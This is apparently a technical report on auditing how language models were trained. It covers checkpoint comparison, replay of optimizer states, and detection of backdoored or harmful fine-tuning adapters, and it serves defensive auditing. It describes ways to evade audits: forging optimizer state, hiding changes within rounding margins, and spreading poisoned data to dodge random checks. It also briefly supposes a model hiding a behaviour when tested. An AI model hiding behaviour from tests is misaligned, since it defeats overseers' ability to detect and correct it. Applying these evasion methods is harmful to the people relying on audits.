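Stage-wise model diffing, an older technique that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, looks for features that training altered rather than features that became more active. They fitted a dictionary to a model before fine-tuning, continued fitting it on the fine-tuned model, and looked for features whose directions had changed. They introduced the new weights and the new text one at a time, in both orders, which let them separate the effects of the two. The "stages" are these steps in refitting the dictionary, but an auditor could also carry a dictionary from one training checkpoint to the next in this way.

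Outsiders can compare checkpoints on their own only if the developer publishes them, as with the OLMo 2 run that Aranguri and McGrath examined.

### How many checkpoints a search needs

A pretraining run of 2 trillion tokens with a checkpoint every 40 billion tokens produces 50 checkpoints. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) published checkpoints at this spacing for a family of experimental language models. Their study is not about safety, but it shows that such a release is feasible.

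Suppose the untrained model lacks some behaviour, the last checkpoint has it, and the behaviour stays once it appears. An auditor can then find when it appeared by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half of the remaining run. Six tests are enough for 50 checkpoints, because 2⁶ = 64 is more than 50. In this example, the behaviour appears after 900 billion tokens.

| Test | Checkpoint | Tokens seen | Behaviour | Onset lies between |
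|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1,000 billion | present | 0 and 1,000 billion |
| 2 | 12 | 480 billion | absent | 480 and 1,000 billion |
| 3 | 18 | 720 billion | absent | 720 and 1,000 billion |
| 4 | 21 | 840 billion | absent | 840 and 1,000 billion |
| 5 | 23 | 920 billion | present | 840 and 920 billion |
| 6 | 22 | 880 billion | absent | 880 and 920 billion |

For a model with 32 billion weights, 50 checkpoints take 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. An auditor using binary search to find when a behaviour appeared needs to download only six of them, or 384 gigabytes, but the developer has to keep all 50 because nobody knows in advance which six the search will need. Halving the spacing between checkpoints from 40 billion tokens to 20 billion would double the storage but add only one test.

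Each test must also be reliable, because one wrong result sends the rest of the search into the wrong part of the training run. If a checkpoint shows the behaviour in 5% of its answers, an auditor who reads 20 answers has a 36% chance of missing it. Reading 90 answers lowers this to about 1%. A behaviour that grows slowly does not start at a single point, so the auditor has to choose a threshold, such as 5%, and search for where the rate crosses it.

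The search result is more useful if the auditor can look up the training data from that interval. Oba and colleagues published code that reconstructs the order of the training data and lists the documents used to train any checkpoint. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so later checkpoints differ only in the data they were trained on. In most runs the learning rate falls over time, which could also cause some of the change between checkpoints.

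Even so, the documents from the interval may not have caused the behaviour, which may have been building up for a long time and only crossed the threshold then. To test whether they caused it, someone would have to restart training from the previous checkpoint without those documents, which requires the optimizer state as well as the weights.

### Behaviours that come and go

The halving search can mislead badly if a behaviour disappears and returns. Suppose it is present from 240 to 800 billion tokens, disappears, and returns permanently at 1,520 billion. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint, at 1,000 billion, finds nothing and discards the first half. The search ends between 1,480 and 1,520 billion. The auditor would then look there for the data that taught the behaviour, although the model first learned it more than a trillion tokens earlier. If the behaviour had never returned, it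 would be absent from the final model and the auditor would have no reason to search.

An evenly spaced sweep is safer. Testing every fifth checkpoint takes ten tests and would find the behaviour at 400, 600 and 800 billion tokens, then again from 1,600 billion. The auditor could then use halving searches to narrow down when each change happened. A sweep with a gap of *s* tokens between tests always catches an episode that lasts at least *s*. A shorter episode of length *L*, starting at a random point, has an *L*/*s* chance of including a tested checkpoint. Even by testing all 50 checkpoints, the auditor would miss an episode of 10 billion tokens three times out of four.

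An auditor also cannot tell from a sweep whether a behaviour has gone or the model has learned to hide it. To find out, the auditor needs to examine the later checkpoints with a method other than the original test, such as suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, or changing its beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### Which checkpoints to keep and share

The evidence on reward-seeking and on awareness of tests and graders comes from post-training, much of it from RL, so a developer that will share only a few extra checkpoints should choose most of them from that stage. The table lists the extra checkpoints in order of priority, assuming auditors already have the base and released models. The order is a judgement based on models from two companies, and a trait that comes mainly from pretraining data would need a different order.

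| Priority | Checkpoint | What it lets an auditor separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last one before RL | What the model learned from example answers and preferences, and what it learned from RL |
| 2 | The last one before safety training, if that is a separate stage | A tendency that never arose, and one that safety training removed or hid |
| 3 | Two from within RL, about a third and two thirds of the way through | A steady rise, a sudden change and a temporary episode |
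| 4 | The end of the main part of pretraining, before mid-training | What came from general text, and what came from the selected data and assistant-style examples |

These five checkpoints would take up 320 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights. If the developer mixes safety training into RL, the second row does not apply, and the developer should instead say when it added each kind of safety task.

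Dozens of interval checkpoints from pretraining are worth publishing mainly for researchers who want to trace a behaviour to particular documents, and they are much less useful unless the developer also publishes the order of the training data. For RL, a developer should keep the interval checkpoints even if it does not share them at first. If an audit finds a sharp change between two shared checkpoints, the developer can provide the ones in between.

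## Using optimizer states to check how a model was trained

Auditors need a checkpoint's optimizer state to check whether training ran as the developer declared. The comparisons of answers, activations and weights described so far require only the weights, because the optimizer state has no effect on how a model answers a prompt. A developer might publish its training data but leave out a few hundred documents that planted a backdoor. To look for such an omission, an auditor can use a procedure called replay, which involves loading a saved checkpoint, repeating the next training step with the declared data, and checking whether the result matches the developer's record.

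### Why weights alone are not enough

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, first updates the two running averages *m* and *v* with the new gradient. It then changes each weight *w* as follows:

*w* ← *w* − η[*m̂*/(√*v̂* + ε) + λ*w*]

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction that matters only early in a run. After *t* steps, *m̂* = *m*/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and *v̂* = *v*/(1 − β₂ᵗ).

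The table shows what happens to one weight late in training with two different values of *m* from the step before. The gradient is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.0001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, *v* = 0.01, and there is no weight decay.

| | Previous *m* = +0.1 | Previous *m* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| New *m* | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 |
| New *v* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in the weight | −0.0001 | +0.00008 |

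Both columns start with the same weight and use the same data, but the weight moves in opposite directions. An auditor with only the weights cannot tell which result is correct.

A dishonest developer could exploit this if it were able to choose the previous *m* after the step. Suppose training on hidden data moved the weight up by 0.00008, when honest training would have moved it down by 0.0001. The developer could claim that the previous *m* was −0.1, and the step would pass the check. The developer therefore has to commit to its optimizer states before it knows which steps the auditor will check, and the auditor has to confirm that those states follow from earlier steps.

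### Replaying a fine-tuning run

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for clients who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider might skip work to save money or tamper with the training. Each checkpoint holds the full training state.

| Part of the state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Trainable weights (here a LoRA adapter, with the base model fixed) | The replay has no starting point |
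| Both AdamW averages | Weights move by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction |
| Optimizer step counter | The early-training correction is wrong |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Every weight change has the wrong size |
| Random-number state | Any random choices during training come out differently |
| Place in the data | The auditor trains on the wrong examples |

The provider records a hash for every step and saves the full state as a checkpoint every few steps. After training, it seals the records with a hash that depends on all of them. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed, so the provider cannot correct just the steps that the auditor will check. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays training up to that step and compares the results with the sealed records.

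Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false report of the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. They then picked ten steps at random to audit. The first seven passed, but the system rejected step 35 because the recorded change was zero and the replayed change was 0.085. The audit stopped there, after replaying 34 steps. It took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate, targeted checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two deviations.

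In a test on a smaller model, the researchers altered the saved *m* values in an honest record and recalculated the seal to match. The replay also exposed this alteration.

To save time, the system also checks steps with unusual losses or weight changes more often. When the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five or ten steps of a 100-step run, this reduced the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of picking an altered step. The median audit took 49% or 67% less time than with purely random selection. But skipped updates did not stand out in the measurements, and that audit took 38% longer. The researchers also used the locations of the altered steps to decide how many checks to run, which a real auditor could not do. Since the provider supplies the measurements, it could make altered steps look ordinary. An auditor should therefore choose a good share of the steps at random.

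### Rounding errors can hide tampering

*REPLAYAUDIT* requires the replay to match the record exactly, and in tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 steps matched. For an exact match, the auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. On different hardware, even a faithful replay usually gives slightly different numbers.

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the total, because it rounds after nearly every operation. For example, if a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of processor combine the parts in different orders, so they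 can get different totals from the same numbers.

Earlier methods dealt with this by accepting small differences. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer keeps intermediate states and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier repeats selected updates, prioritizing large ones, and accepts results that are close enough to the recorded weights.

An attacker can hide changes within the margin of error a check allows. If the check accepts an error of 0.000001 in a weight at each step, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can move that weight by 0.001 over 1,000 steps, ten times the 0.0001 step from honest training in the example above. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Fang and colleagues as evidence that such margins let attackers build up changes unnoticed.

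Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's proof-of-training-data method (2023) relies on the fact that models tend to fit recently seen examples especially well. A verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says the model had just trained on. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a model trained on all the declared data plus a few hundred hidden documents could still pass, and that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

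In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) also accept rounding differences but compare gradients instead of weights, because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They measured how much gradients differed between honest runs on different processors and set a limit from the results. This limit rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training settings stayed the same. They then tested an attack designed to change selected predictions while staying within each method's limits. The attack defeated proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting each, but never *OVIG*.

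*OVIG* saves the optimizer state for replay, but Su and colleagues exclude attacks on that state from their security claims. The false *m* in the worked example is such an attack, so an auditor who expects deliberate tampering has reason to prefer an exact match.

### Open-1B

Open-1B, released in September 2026 by the company Gensyn, is a language model whose pretraining anyone can replay exactly on different hardware. It has 1.6 billion weights. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and about 28 days on 48 H100 processors. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a tool for replaying steps and a checkpoint from every 100th step.

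The training program uses RepOps, a library that performs each calculation the same way on Nvidia processors, Apple graphics processors and CPUs. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order. Some chips can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round after each step, so RepOps always rounds twice. It also replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics processors do. Each random number depends only on a seed and a position in the sequence, not on how many processors share the work.

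The data order is equally independent of the number of machines. During training, six machines with eight processors each calculated gradients in parallel and combined them in a fixed pattern. With *g*₁ to *g*₆ as the machines' gradients, the sum was

[(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄)] + (*g*₅ + *g*₆)

To replay a step, a single computer does the work of all 48 processors one after another, adds the gradients in this order and applies the AdamW update. It then compares the result with the hash published for that step, which covers the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. Gensyn had to restart the run several times during training, and each time it used the same kind of comparison to check the repeated steps against their earlier hashes.

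Exact replay was slow. On six machines, ordinary optimized software processed data 5.2 times as fast as Gensyn's, or 6.7 times as fast when Gensyn's also calculated the hashes. Gensyn used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the model because reproducible 16-bit arithmetic was even slower. After the same amount of data, the 8-bit model also predicted text somewhat less well than an ordinary 16-bit version. The settings that *REPLAYAUDIT* needs for an exact match slowed the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model by only 13% to 50%. Those settings don't have to work across different types of hardware, so a developer can save a lot of computing time by giving auditors access to the same type of processor it used for training.

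Donaghy and colleagues write that their checkpoints include the optimizer state in 32-bit precision and that they have released every checkpoint. They do not explicitly say that the public files include the optimizer state. An auditor should confirm this first, because a replay from the middle of the run would fail without the optimizer state.

The RepOps library is proprietary, even though the training code is public. If the library contained an error or had been deliberately tampered with, every replay that used it could reproduce the same wrong result and appear to confirm the run. An independent version of the library would make the check more convincing. Auditors also need to keep the exact software version. Gensyn warns in its documentation for a related tool, which makes models' answers reproducible, that an update slightly changed one calculation and that some older records may no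 longer pass verification.

### How many steps to check

Later steps do not reveal an earlier deviation. If a developer used hidden data at step 5,000, step 5,001 can still follow correctly from the altered weights, so the auditor has to replay step 5,000 itself. Suppose a developer altered *k* of *N* steps and an auditor checks *s* steps at random. Xia and colleagues give the chance of picking at least one altered step as

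*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*)/C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The table applies this formula to Open-1B's 80,957 steps.

| Altered steps | Chance of picking one in 1,000 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | about 76,900 |
| 10 | 12% | about 21,000 |
| 100 | 71% | about 2,400 |

An attacker may not need many steps to teach a model a backdoor. For most of the run, each Open-1B step used 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens, so a few hundred poisoned documents would fit into one step. One update might not teach the backdoor, but the attacker could spread the documents over ten steps and still have a good chance of escaping 1,000 checks.

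Each check also takes more work than the table suggests. Open-1B's public checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so to replay a step between two of them, an auditor must first replay every step since the earlier one. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen steps means replaying about 35,000 different steps, or 43% of the run. The auditor can compare all of these with their hashes, which makes detection more likely than the table shows. But at the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and about a year for the whole audit.

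The auditor could instead replay ten complete intervals between checkpoints, which is only 1,000 steps and would take about ten days. The chance of detection would be about 73% if a developer had placed one altered step in each of 100 intervals, but 1.2% if it had placed all 100 in the same interval.

Gensyn therefore proposes that many people share the audit. If 810 auditors each replayed one interval on an H100, they could cover the whole run in about a day, though ordinary home computers would take much longer. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch by repeating the step. But if an auditor falsely reported that an interval had passed, nobody would notice unless someone else replayed it, so more than one auditor should check each interval.

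The auditors must also check that the run started from the declared weights, since a backdoor could already be present before the first step. They must check that the final state matches the released model too, because the developer could have continued training after the last recorded step.

### Storage

The table shows how much optimizer states add to the checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights. The last column assumes 810 checkpoints, about as many as Open-1B has.

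| Contents of each checkpoint | One checkpoint | 810 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 11 TB |
| 16-bit weights and two 32-bit averages, as in Open-1B | 70 GB | 57 TB |
| 32-bit weights and two 32-bit averages | 84 GB | 68 TB |

The rest of the training state takes up very little space. Small projects already publish optimizer states. For example, each file in *GeoNexus*, a set of checkpoints from a pilot model with 130 million weights, contains the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data.

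A developer can reduce storage by saving full states less often and saving a hash for every step. 32-byte hashes for all of Open-1B's steps would take less than 3 megabytes. If the run is exactly reproducible, the developer can also delete a full state and recreate it later from an earlier one.

Wider spacing between saved states makes replays longer and, if the method does not require an exact match, gives rounding differences more time to grow. Su and colleagues found that *OVIG* stopped every attack they tried, even with 2,000 steps between saved states. On a Qwen3 model, this spacing reduced the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step.

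LoRA fine-tuning needs much less space because the optimizer keeps averages only for the adapter. At 12 bytes for each weight and its averages, an adapter with 20 million weights takes 240 megabytes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires a developer to show the auditor its data and training states. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it proves mathematically that a calculation gave a particular result and reveals nothing else about the private numbers involved.

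Proving each training step is still very slow. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At 15 minutes per step, a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years to prove, even for a model as small as VGG-11.

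Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving how a finished checkpoint scores on a test. The developer first commits to the weights, then the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. Such a proof could show, for instance, how likely the model is to produce a given set of refusals, but not which data the developer used or whether any training step followed the declared procedure.

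### When to ask for optimizer states

An auditor who wants to know what training changed, or when, should usually ask for more sets of weights rather than optimizer states. One full training state of 84 gigabytes takes as much storage as six 16-bit checkpoints. Optimizer states are worth the storage when someone needs to verify a declared run, or to restart training without particular documents to test whether they caused a behaviour. The restarted run does not have to match the original exactly, but the auditor should also restart training with the documents included, to see how much the results vary for other reasons.

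To replay a reinforcement learning step, the auditor also needs the model's answers and the scores they received. If the model used outside tools, the auditor needs the tools' exact responses too, because a website or program may respond differently the next time. Open-1B covers only pretraining, and Xia and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so neither shows that replay would work for reinforcement learning, the stage in which Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow.

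Optimizer states would also help others continue the training for harmful purposes. A developer that does not want to publish them can seal them and give access only to approved auditors.

Even a complete and exact replay does not show that a model is safe. Xia and colleagues treat harmful data that the provider has declared as out of scope, because training on it is a correct execution of the agreed plan. Gensyn built Open-1B's dataset of 332 million documents from public collections and relied mainly on the collections' existing quality filters. If someone had planted a backdoor through a few hundred poisoned pages in those collections, the model would pass every replay and still contain it. But auditors who have verified every step know that the model trained only on the published data, so they can search that data for the cause of a suspicious behaviour.

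## Auditing adapters and other fine-tuned copies

Replay works only if whoever trained the model kept and shared the records, and most people who upload models share much less. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, name a training dataset in their metadata. Auditors therefore usually have to work from a fine-tuned copy's weights, and they need to know exactly which model its maker started from.

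### What an adapter file contains

In practice, the correction *BA* that a LoRA adapter adds to a weight matrix also has a scaling factor:

Δ*W* = (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *r* is the rank, the inner width that *B* and *A* share, and α is a constant that the maker chooses.

An adapter released separately gives the auditor the exact weight difference, with no subtraction needed. Many makers instead merge the adapter into the base and publish only the sum, *W* + Δ*W*. The auditor can then recover Δ*W* only by subtracting the same *W*, and rounding may blur the result. Subtracting a different base *V* gives

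(*W* + Δ*W*) − *V* = Δ*W* + (*W* − *V*)

The second term can be far larger than the first. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) found eight models that are labeled as fine-tuned from the assistant Qwen3-1.7B but are much closer to its base model. Relative to the size of the weights, they differ from the assistant by 9.5% and from the base by 0.09%. An auditor who trusted the label would study a difference about a hundred times too large, consisting almost entirely of the weight changes from Alibaba's assistant training with their signs reversed.

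An auditor can also get the scaling factor wrong, because the shapes of the matrices reveal *r* but not α, and some adapters divide α by √*r* instead of *r*. With α = 16 and *r* = 8, the factor is 2 under the usual rule and 5.7 under the other. The adapter's configuration file normally gives these settings, but it is often missing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, listed 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models and found no configuration file in the main folder of 1,246 of them.

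### Placing an unknown adapter among known ones

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses the weight difference to judge how strongly fine-tuning trained a model to comply with harmful requests. TRACE does not require running the model or having its training data.

The auditor first trains three groups of reference adapters from the same base. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, another learns to refuse them, and the third learns ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. Averaging the weight changes within each group gives μ_C for compliance, μ_S for refusal and μ_B for ordinary tasks. The auditor combines the last two into one harmless reference, μ_N = (μ_S + μ_B)/2, and looks for the amounts γ_C and γ_N, neither below zero, that bring

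γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

as close as possible to the unknown Δ*W*. The score is

*s* = γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N)

Suppose a weight change had only two numbers, with μ_C = (4, 1) and μ_N = (1, 3). An unknown change of (1.4, 2.0) equals 0.2μ_C + 0.6μ_N, so its score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

For Qwen3-14B, the score averaged 0.10 when none of the training examples were harmful and 0.85 when all of them were, so it does not equal the share of harmful examples. Because the scale also differs between base models, an auditor has to set a separate threshold for each one.

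Bao and colleagues trained 760 adapters for four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each adapter learned from 100 examples, and the share that were harmful ranged from none to all. The rank correlation between this share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 would mean that the score put every adapter in the right order.

A larger harmful share also means more prompts about harmful subjects, so the score might have reflected the subject instead of the behaviour. To check, the researchers trained pairs of adapters on the same prompts in the same order and changed only whether the answers to harmful requests complied or refused. The score rose with the number of harmful prompts when the answers complied, but stayed much lower when they refused. An adapter trained to comply outscored one trained to refuse about 99% of the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison had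 failed a similar check on a LoRA backdoor, where refusal words ranked near the top for both the backdoored model and its control.

The method needs few reference adapters. Even one per group gave correlations of at least 0.919. Four per group came close to the results of the full set of 16 for Llama and Mistral, and eight did so for Qwen and OLMo. That means 12 or 24 short training runs per base model, which one organization could do once and share. LoRA adapters also worked as references for ranking models whose makers had changed all the weights, with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991, so the method can work on complete fine-tuned copies if the auditor has their base model.

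### Small harmful shares and unfamiliar harms

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other detectors. The table gives the chance that an adapter with some harmful training scores higher than a harmless one, averaged over the four base models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | What it examines | 1% harmful | 5% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Weight change, compared with reference adapters | 0.718 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
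| UpdateNorm | Overall size of the weight change | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.963 |
| Spectral | Statistics of the change's singular values | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.688 | 0.828 |
| Adapted *Watch the Weights* | Strongest directions of the change | 0.471 | 0.484 | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| CANARY | Change in activations on 30 fixed prompts | 0.548 | 0.650 | 0.793 | 0.735 |
| PEFTGuard | Weight change, read by a trained classifier | 0.481 | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.316 |

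The comparison probably makes TRACE look better than it is. The researchers had to rebuild CANARY from its published description, and they applied the *Watch the Weights* method to matrices that the original does not use, because those were the only ones their adapters changed.

The weak result at 1% is less worrying than it looks, because 1% of a 100-example run is a single harmful example, which the model saw 16 times. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 10,000 examples from many sources, up to 10% of them harmful. The original references still ranked these adapters well, with correlations of 0.979 and 0.992. With 1% harmful examples, each complying adapter outscored its refusing twin, but the average gap was 0.26 for Llama and only 0.06 for Qwen. Three pairs per model are too few to show how often an auditor would miss such a case.

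TRACE can fail completely on a kind of harm that its references do not include, because a low score means only that the adapter does not resemble the harmful references. When Bao and colleagues tested adapters with a backdoor that produced toxic answers after a trigger word, TRACE usually scored them as safer than clean adapters, and its detection figure was 0.232. Adding 24 backdoored references for each base model raised the figure to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen. The new references came from the same attack as the test adapters, so an auditor facing an unknown attack should expect worse results.

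Most public adapters also change more of the model than the ones Bao and colleagues tested, which changed only the query and value matrices, two of the four in each attention mechanism. In Kliukovkin's survey, 9.5% of adapters changed only those two, while 75.4% changed all seven main matrices in each layer. An auditor could score just the query and value changes, but would then miss harmful training that affected only the other five. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning and training in several stages to future work.

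### Detectors trained on backdoored adapters

Other researchers report perfect results in detecting backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's attention matrices and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier correctly labelled every test adapter for three small base models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that statistics on the size of the weight changes were enough to separate backdoored from clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

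In Bao and colleagues' backdoor test, the size of the change did no better than guessing, whatever the share of poisoned examples. Size also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a detector based on it can work perfectly on adapters from one laboratory and fail on a public collection whose makers all used different settings. Before relying on such a detector, an auditor should test it on harmless adapters from many makers.

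Comparing models' outputs may reveal backdoors that an analysis of their weights misses. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When it read a comparison of the models' outputs instead, it flagged 41 of them and one of 48 clean adapters. One of the weight summary's main tables was empty because the adapters changed only attention matrices and the table covered a different part of each layer.

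### Finding the model a copy came from

Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to Ritch. Nobody knows how many are fine-tuned copies, because naming a base model is optional and the site does not verify the base given (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Of the 1.9 million models that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* covers, 29.6% named a base. The true share of copies must be higher, since many copies name no base. A model's description page sometimes identifies the base. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports that a program reading only these pages found the right base for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models.

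When makers do name a base, they usually seem to get the family right. Ritch checked 101 declared parents against the models' weights and found two that did not match at all. The sample was not random, so the result does not give an error rate for the whole site. The count also leaves out near misses like the eight Qwen models, whose listed parent was a close relative of the likely one. Near misses matter for an audit because the subtraction needs the exact version.

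Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, also called modelDNA, that searches for a copy's base model without downloading the whole copy. It reads short blocks of numbers from fixed positions in each matrix, a total of 100 to 300 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, and compares them with the same positions in 37 known base models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that the match is obvious. On a scale where 1 means identical, a compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this similarity with three other measurements, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90%. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and reported no match in 107 wrong pairings.

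The tool often cannot choose between close relatives. A fine-tune of Mistral 7B may match versions 0.1 and 0.3 about equally well, and the tool then reports a tie. The auditor can settle it by downloading both candidates and calculating the relative distance

‖*W*′ − *W*‖/‖*W*‖

for each, where *W*′ is the copy and *W* the candidate. Ritch used this measure to identify the likely parent of the eight Qwen models.

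Someone who wants to hide a copy's origin can reorder or rotate its weights without changing what it does. Bin Adil and Aamir say this defeats three of their four measurements. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), Thakur and Khoury designed a similarity score that stayed the same when they disguised models in these ways. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for auditors who cannot get the copy's weights. It checks whether the copy's answers agree with the suspected parent's more often than unrelated models' answers do.

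The weight tests cannot identify the base of an unmerged adapter, because they compare inherited weights and the adapter file contains none. The adapter's matrix shapes rule out some candidates. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) mentions public adapters whose shapes do not fit their stated base, a mistake anyone would notice when loading them. But different versions of a model often have the same shapes. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found an adapter listed for Llama 3.1 on its page but for Llama 3 in its configuration file. When they merged it into Llama 3.1 with three other adapters, the model's score on school mathematics fell by 21.7 percentage points. When they replaced it with a correctly matched adapter, the score fell by 9.2 points. An auditor could easily have blamed the larger drop on harmful training.

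### What to release with an adapter

| What to release | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The unmerged adapter file | It gives the exact weight change, with no subtraction or rounding |
| The exact base version, with a hash for each of its weight files | The adapter does not reveal its base, and close relatives can have the same shapes |
| The rank, α, and whether the maker divided α by *r* or √*r* | Without these, the auditor may apply the change at the wrong strength |

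The adapter file adds little to the size of a release. In Kliukovkin's survey, the median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 mebibytes, about 1% of the size of the full model at 16 bits per weight. The maker should publish a hash for the adapter too, so later readers can tell whether someone has replaced the file. Aharon and colleagues gave shortened hashes for the six Llama adapters they considered merging.

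A maker who distributes a merged model should publish the unmerged adapter alongside it. The auditor can then merge the adapter into the base and check that the result matches the distributed weights, apart from small rounding differences. Without this check, the maker could show auditors a harmless adapter and distribute something else. A maker who fine-tuned all the weights has no adapter to publish and should release the complete weights with the base's version and hashes.

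An adapter contains only the changes from the last round of fine-tuning. If its base model was itself a fine-tuned copy, that model could already contain a backdoor that neither the adapter nor its TRACE score would show. The adapter's maker should therefore name every model in the chain back to the original developer's release, with hashes for each, so that an auditor can examine every step.

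## What open-weight developers release

An auditor who traces a fine-tuned copy back to its origin has only what the original developer published. Developers of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 release the finished assistant and sometimes the base model. Developers of some smaller, fully open models also release intermediate checkpoints and the training data.

The table shows what developers list in their papers, announcements and model cards (public pages describing each model). It covers releases up to November 2026, all of which include the finished model's weights.

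| Release | Base | Stage checkpoints | Interval checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | 15.5 trillion tokens, no datasets named |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published |
| Qwen3.5-9B (March 2026) | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | No datasets named |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro (2026) | Yes, for both | Not listed | Not listed | More than 32 trillion tokens, no datasets named |
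| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Undisclosed |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (August 2026) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Undisclosed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A base model that is "not listed" may still be public. None of these developers states that it is holding back a base model, and a missing entry can be an oversight. For example, Qwen's dated list of releases includes Qwen3.5-9B but omits its base model, which anyone can download. The list is therefore not enough to determine whether the larger Qwen3.5 models, with 122 and 397 billion weights, have public base models.

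DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba list no optimizer states or separate adapters for any of these models. An auditor who wants to replay part of Olmo 3's training should first check whether its checkpoint files include the optimizer state.

### Kimi K3, a finished model without its history

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot also released a technical report, fast low-level code for the attention mechanism, a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale (The Decoder, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). These help other companies run the model, but they don't help an auditor find out how it came to behave as it does.

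Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a single post-trained model. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its platform, notes that the card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected them. Auditors have white-box access to K3, but to learn what post-training changed, they would need a substitute for a base model, such as a safety prompt.

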